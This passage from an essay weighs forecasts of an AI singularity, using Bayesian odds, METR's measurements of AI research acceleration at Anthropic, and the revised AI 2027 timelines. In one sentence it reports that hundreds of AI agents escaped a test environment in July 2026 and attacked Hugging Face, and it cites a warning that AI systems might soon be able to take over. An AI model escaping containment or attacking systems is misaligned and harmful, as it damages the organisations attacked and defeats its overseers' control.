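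Now suppose that someone finds evidence 50 times likelier if the forecast is true than if it is false. A chance of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Fifty times that is 50 to 99, and 50 ÷ 149 is about 34%. The starting point still matters a great deal:

| Chance before | After evidence 5 times likelier | After evidence 50 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1% | 5% | 34% |
| 3% | 13% | 61% |

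The failure of earlier prophecies is therefore a good reason to start with a low probability, but strong evidence should still raise it. For example, a finding we'd expect to see half the time if a singularity were coming, and one time in a hundred if it weren't, would raise the probability from 1% to 34%. A later finding that was ten times as likely if the forecast were false as if it were true would lower it to 5%.

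Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. If three independent findings are each four times more likely when the forecast is true than when it is false, together they multiply its odds by 64, which raises a probability of 1% to 39%. But if all three measure the same fact, they are worth about as much as one finding, which raises 1% to 4%. Most measurements of AI progress test the same few models on overlapping kinds of task.

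### If nothing comparable has happened

Some people think AI is so unlike anything before it that no historical reference class applies. The American economist Tyler Cowen argued in March 2023 that people in the West had spent decades sheltered from radical technological change. He wrote that nobody can foresee what AI will do, just as nobody foresaw the effects of printing when it began, and that every particular future, including extinction, is a distant possibility. He thought people should learn to live with radical uncertainty and go ahead with AI, since their shelter from change was ending with or without it.

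Scott Alexander replied within days, accusing Cowen of the "safe uncertainty fallacy" of reasoning from "we have no idea what will happen" to "so it will be fine". If a giant alien spaceship were approaching Earth, we'd know nothing about its crew's intentions, and nobody would find that reassuring. Alexander added that someone who knows nothing about a claim should start by giving it a 50% probability, which is what Laplace's rule gives before any cases have been observed.

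A singularity, a collapse and muddling through exclude one another, so they can't each have a 50% chance. Ignorance doesn't give a probability until somebody decides how to divide up the possibilities, and people can argue over that division just as they argue over which reference class to use.

Cowen is right that any detailed story about the future is improbable. But if twenty mutually exclusive stories of enormous change each have a 2% chance, there is a 40% chance that one of them happens. Enormous change can therefore be quite likely even when every description of it is probably wrong. His argument works well against people who are confident about one scenario. It gives no reason to expect small changes, and he didn't claim that it did.

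### What people now forecast

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case for gradual change. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they accept that a normal technology can have enormous effects. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan separates invention, such as a new language model, from innovation, such as a code editor that uses the model. Diffusion follows as people try the product and then slowly adapt what they do. We can learn about invention by testing a model, but very little about innovation or diffusion, much as nobody could predict from the existence of electric motors when factories would change.

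Few of Narayanan and Kapoor's opponents deny that diffusion takes time. A LessWrong critique, *ai is not normal technology*, concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but argues that the more important question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Evidence about the pace of hiring won't settle that separate question. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two outlooks.

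Narayanan restated his view in September 2026, after the AI company Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research its Claude models were leading, which was about a quarter in August. He replied that delegating tasks isn't the same as automating them, and that several further steps are needed to get from there to faster progress, to machines that improve themselves, and to an "intelligence explosion", in which each improvement speeds up the next. He pointed to software companies where AI already writes nearly all the code. They ship products moderately faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much better off their users are. He expects humans to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He therefore predicts no sudden jump even when AI can do every task that anyone can write down.

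The best-known forecast of sudden change is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. Ten months later, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had revised the 65% to about 75%.

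At 65% of the forecast pace, the events predicted for January 2027, 21 months after publication, would come about 32 months after it (21 ÷ 0.65), in December 2027. Those predicted for the end of 2027 would come in the middle of 2029. At 75% of the pace, the whole sequence would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. A forecast that is late by a third on the way to its main event has been much more accurate than Burnham was, but nobody can judge its prediction of the main event yet, because that event is still in the future.

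They have also changed their minds in public several times:

| Date | What they expected |
|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's even-odds date for an "automated coder" is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | He moves it to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | He gives a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All of them think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

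An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A superhuman AI researcher is one so useful that the company would rather have no human researchers than have the best ones and no AI. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change mainly to new measurements and one model's impressive performance. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the November change within five days of a single report.

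That last revision deserves some suspicion, because economic forecasters tend to revise too much when they look two or more years ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a similar habit among their own readers when interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. They asked how solid anyone's evidence could be if one product could shift it. The same question applies to readers who adopt a 2027 forecast because of one report. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a detailed newsletter on AI and worries about it a great deal, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting.

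The November forecast also assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but some in the industry want one. In "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and President Donald Trump did not. Amodei set out five things he thinks AI legislation should include in a second essay, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026).

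If companies slow down and no superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong. The declinists Huntington described left the same loophole. The forecasters could close most of it by saying now how large a slowdown would void the forecast and what they expect to see in the meantime.

In the same month, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others wrote a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. They cited tentative extrapolations in which AI could do months-long research projects by mid-2028. The group includes both people who build these systems and people who have spent years warning about them.

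The economist Noah Smith doubts that slowing AI development would help much. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), he argues that if some level of capability sets off an explosion, halving the pace would only delay it, for example from 2032 to 2037. He also thinks steady progress will make AI superhuman in most fields fairly soon, with or without an explosion. This position is awkward for both camps because it predicts an enormous change by extending the recent trend.

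### What the measurements add

Nongqawuse's followers had nothing to check between one promised date and the next, but people who make forecasts about AI can check several series of measurements while they wait. Such measurements can be misread, as population stayed ahead of von Foerster's curve for decades after its growth had stopped accelerating. AI capability is impressive, but a forecast of a singularity should be judged by whether the rate of improvement is itself rising.

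METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model succeeds on half of its attempts at tasks of that length. The horizon was about three and a half minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and about twelve hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is nearly eight doublings in 35 months, or one every four and a half months. This growth is extremely fast, but if the doubling time stays constant, it is exponential and not hyperbolic.

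No particular horizon clearly corresponds to an automated coder, either, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead call a huge weakness of their older method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They now prefer to measure how many times faster programmers work with AI and to extrapolate the amount above 1. If a programmer with AI works 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. One doubling makes the gain 1, for a speed of 2, and three more make it 8, for a speed of 9. Those last three doublings take nine months if each takes three months, but three years if each takes a year. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the doubling time, which they have to estimate from a short and noisy record.

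The leading score on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests has risen quickly and steadily. The writer Ramez Naam argued on Smith's blog in September that there was no sign yet of an acceleration. Anthropic reported that month that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of research.

Newer evidence changes this picture somewhat. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate depends a good deal on what one includes:

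| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own index, with unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| An earlier estimate, without the newest models | 1.7 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| Different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall range | 1.3 to 3 times |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the third and fourth of these, and *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports the rest. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Eighty per cent of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast, slightly less than a doubling. The November result is therefore consistent with what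 Anthropic had said in September, although the two seem to conflict.

The public can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. According to Infobae, METR also admits that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, which may exaggerate real progress, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But the estimate would be too low if automating more research speeds up progress further. METR saw no serious obstacle to continued progress over the next year but said it wasn't confident about this, having changed its mind several times during the investigation.

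Outsiders who look only at released models can still reasonably see no acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that these models fit a single jump in early 2026 with no other change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. If the disagreement depends on models that outsiders can't use, it should shrink when Anthropic releases them.

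### Why a faster worker may not mean a much faster company

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model makes them around twelve times faster. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, but even if they are accurate, the company as a whole could be only 1.7 times as fast. Suppose AI makes people twelve times faster at 45% of the work and doesn't help with the other 55%. A project that took 100 days now takes 55 + 45 ÷ 12, or about 59 days, which is 1.7 times as fast. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 55 days, and the speed-up would be only 1.8. For the company to go much faster, AI has to take over more of the work. If AI made people twelve times faster at 90% of the work, the company would move nearly six times as fast.

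A lot depends on whether the part of the work that AI can't do keeps shrinking. Narayanan thinks it will stop shrinking when what remains is the work between tasks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, thinks AI research is much like mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple addition to solving famous problems within about three years. In both fields, a machine can try thousands of things and check which ones worked.

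The most striking evidence for Patel's side comes from mathematics. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described the claim as unverified. Soon afterwards, Mowshowitz treated it as established in *AI #196* (2026) and reported that Anthropic had cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Unlike a prophecy, such a proof can be checked by a stranger without trusting anyone's motives. It is much less certain that skill at proofs carries over to choosing which experiment to run next, and experiments take time and electricity however clever the researcher is.

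Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress is speeding up, but that each unit of progress requires more research spending. They concluded that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. An explosion requires AI to get better at finding ideas faster than the ideas get harder to find. One year of data from one company can't show whether this is happening, especially when METR's figures are consistent with anything from a slight acceleration to a near tripling.

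The doubling of pace in the November result is what one would expect if machines were starting to improve themselves. But good research tools could also double the pace of research for a year or two and then run out of easy gains, so the result shouldn't astonish someone who thinks AI is a normal technology. If the doubling is three times as likely in the first case, which is a guess, it would raise a 1% probability of self-improvement to 3% and a 34% probability to 61%, so readers who started far apart would remain far apart.

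The record of AI forecasts gives some help, but its errors run in both directions. *The Outside View isn't magic* observes that gaps in people's models tend to close with experience while shared biases persist, so a record of past errors is most useful for correcting those biases. Expert panels underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, which suggests raising their estimates. *AI 2027* predicted progress about a third faster than what followed, at least until the middle of 2026, which suggests lowering its estimates. The record includes only one forecast of an actual singularity whose deadline has arguably passed. In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, as *Is This the Singularity?* (2026) recounts, and 2023 passed without it. Smith gives Vinge's window as 2005 to 2030, and on that reading the forecast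 could still come true.

### Who has a reason to believe it

The idea of a singularity predates the present alarm. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke of technology "approaching some essential singularity" in the 1950s, the British statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Vinge wrote about the singularity in 1993. These were fairly prosperous years in the United States and Britain, so upheaval doesn't seem to have produced the idea, but it has certainly increased interest in it. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked the software company Hugging Face. Far more people now want to know what Vinge thought, and his reputation has followed much the same course as Spengler's.

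A grand narrative helps AI companies much as a forecast of certain victory helped revolutionary parties. It attracts staff who could work elsewhere and investors who must wait years for a profit. Anthropic listed its shares in November, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* (2026). According to a personal blog post, *2027* (2026), Google's chief executive told investors in October that self-improving AI would speed up the company's work over the next twelve months. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that "Superintelligence is arriving", though he runs a laboratory that is trying to build it.

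The commercial motive explains optimistic announcements better than frightening ones. A company about to sell shares doesn't obviously gain by saying that its product could escape human control and that everyone should slow down. Such warnings might still help by making the product sound powerful or, for a leading company, by encouraging rules that hold back its rivals. Both explanations are plausible, but together they would let a cynic attribute anything an executive says to commercial motives, which makes the theory about as hard to test as Huntington's.

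The industry's critics need volunteers too, and movements do better with a near deadline. Common Dreams quotes Hinton's warning that Congress has "maybe a year" to act, and Senator Bernie Sanders and others repeated the call for urgency. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has said AI systems might be able to take over within six to twelve months, and he wants a pause. They may be right, but a movement built around 2027 will have a problem in 2028 if little has happened. Mowshowitz warns against any plan with no fallback if events take longer than expected.

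Claims of inevitability are harder to reconcile with activism. Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, because the advantages of automation are too great for any law to stop it. Stammler would have asked why anyone should campaign about something inevitable. Wang urges his industry to stop treating superintelligence as inevitable, which is at least consistent with asking people to act.

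Sceptics often explain the other side's beliefs by their origin. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, the AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan calls extinction by AI "a made-up risk" that owes its prominence mainly to films and science fiction. That could be a reason to ignore someone who got the belief from a film, but it doesn't answer someone who got it from METR's data. Mounk notes that AI systems train on the same stories and might imitate them, in which case science fiction would have produced some of the danger as well as the fear.

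The sceptics' motives can be examined in the same way. Huang sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown. Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding their framework into a book due in 2027, and a sudden leap in AI that year would be bad for it. In the talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026), a critic of technology in education, rightly treats the word "normal" as a rhetorical choice. People who feel they are losing control of events may also find it comforting to hear AI compared to electricity. None of this counts against the arguments about diffusion, just as Anthropic's share price doesn't count against its benchmarks.

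A better way to weigh these people's views is to ask who would have said something different if the evidence had been different. We can be fairly sure that some of them would have. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have been grading their own forecasts and moving their dates since early 2026. A change of mind from people like these tells us more than another announcement from Wang or another dismissal from Huang.

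The forecasters, however, were mostly reacting to the same report, and not all of them could see the evidence behind it. Five forecasters who move their dates after reading METR's assessment don't provide five independent pieces of evidence. If Anthropic's index exaggerates the company's progress, they will all be wrong for the same reason.
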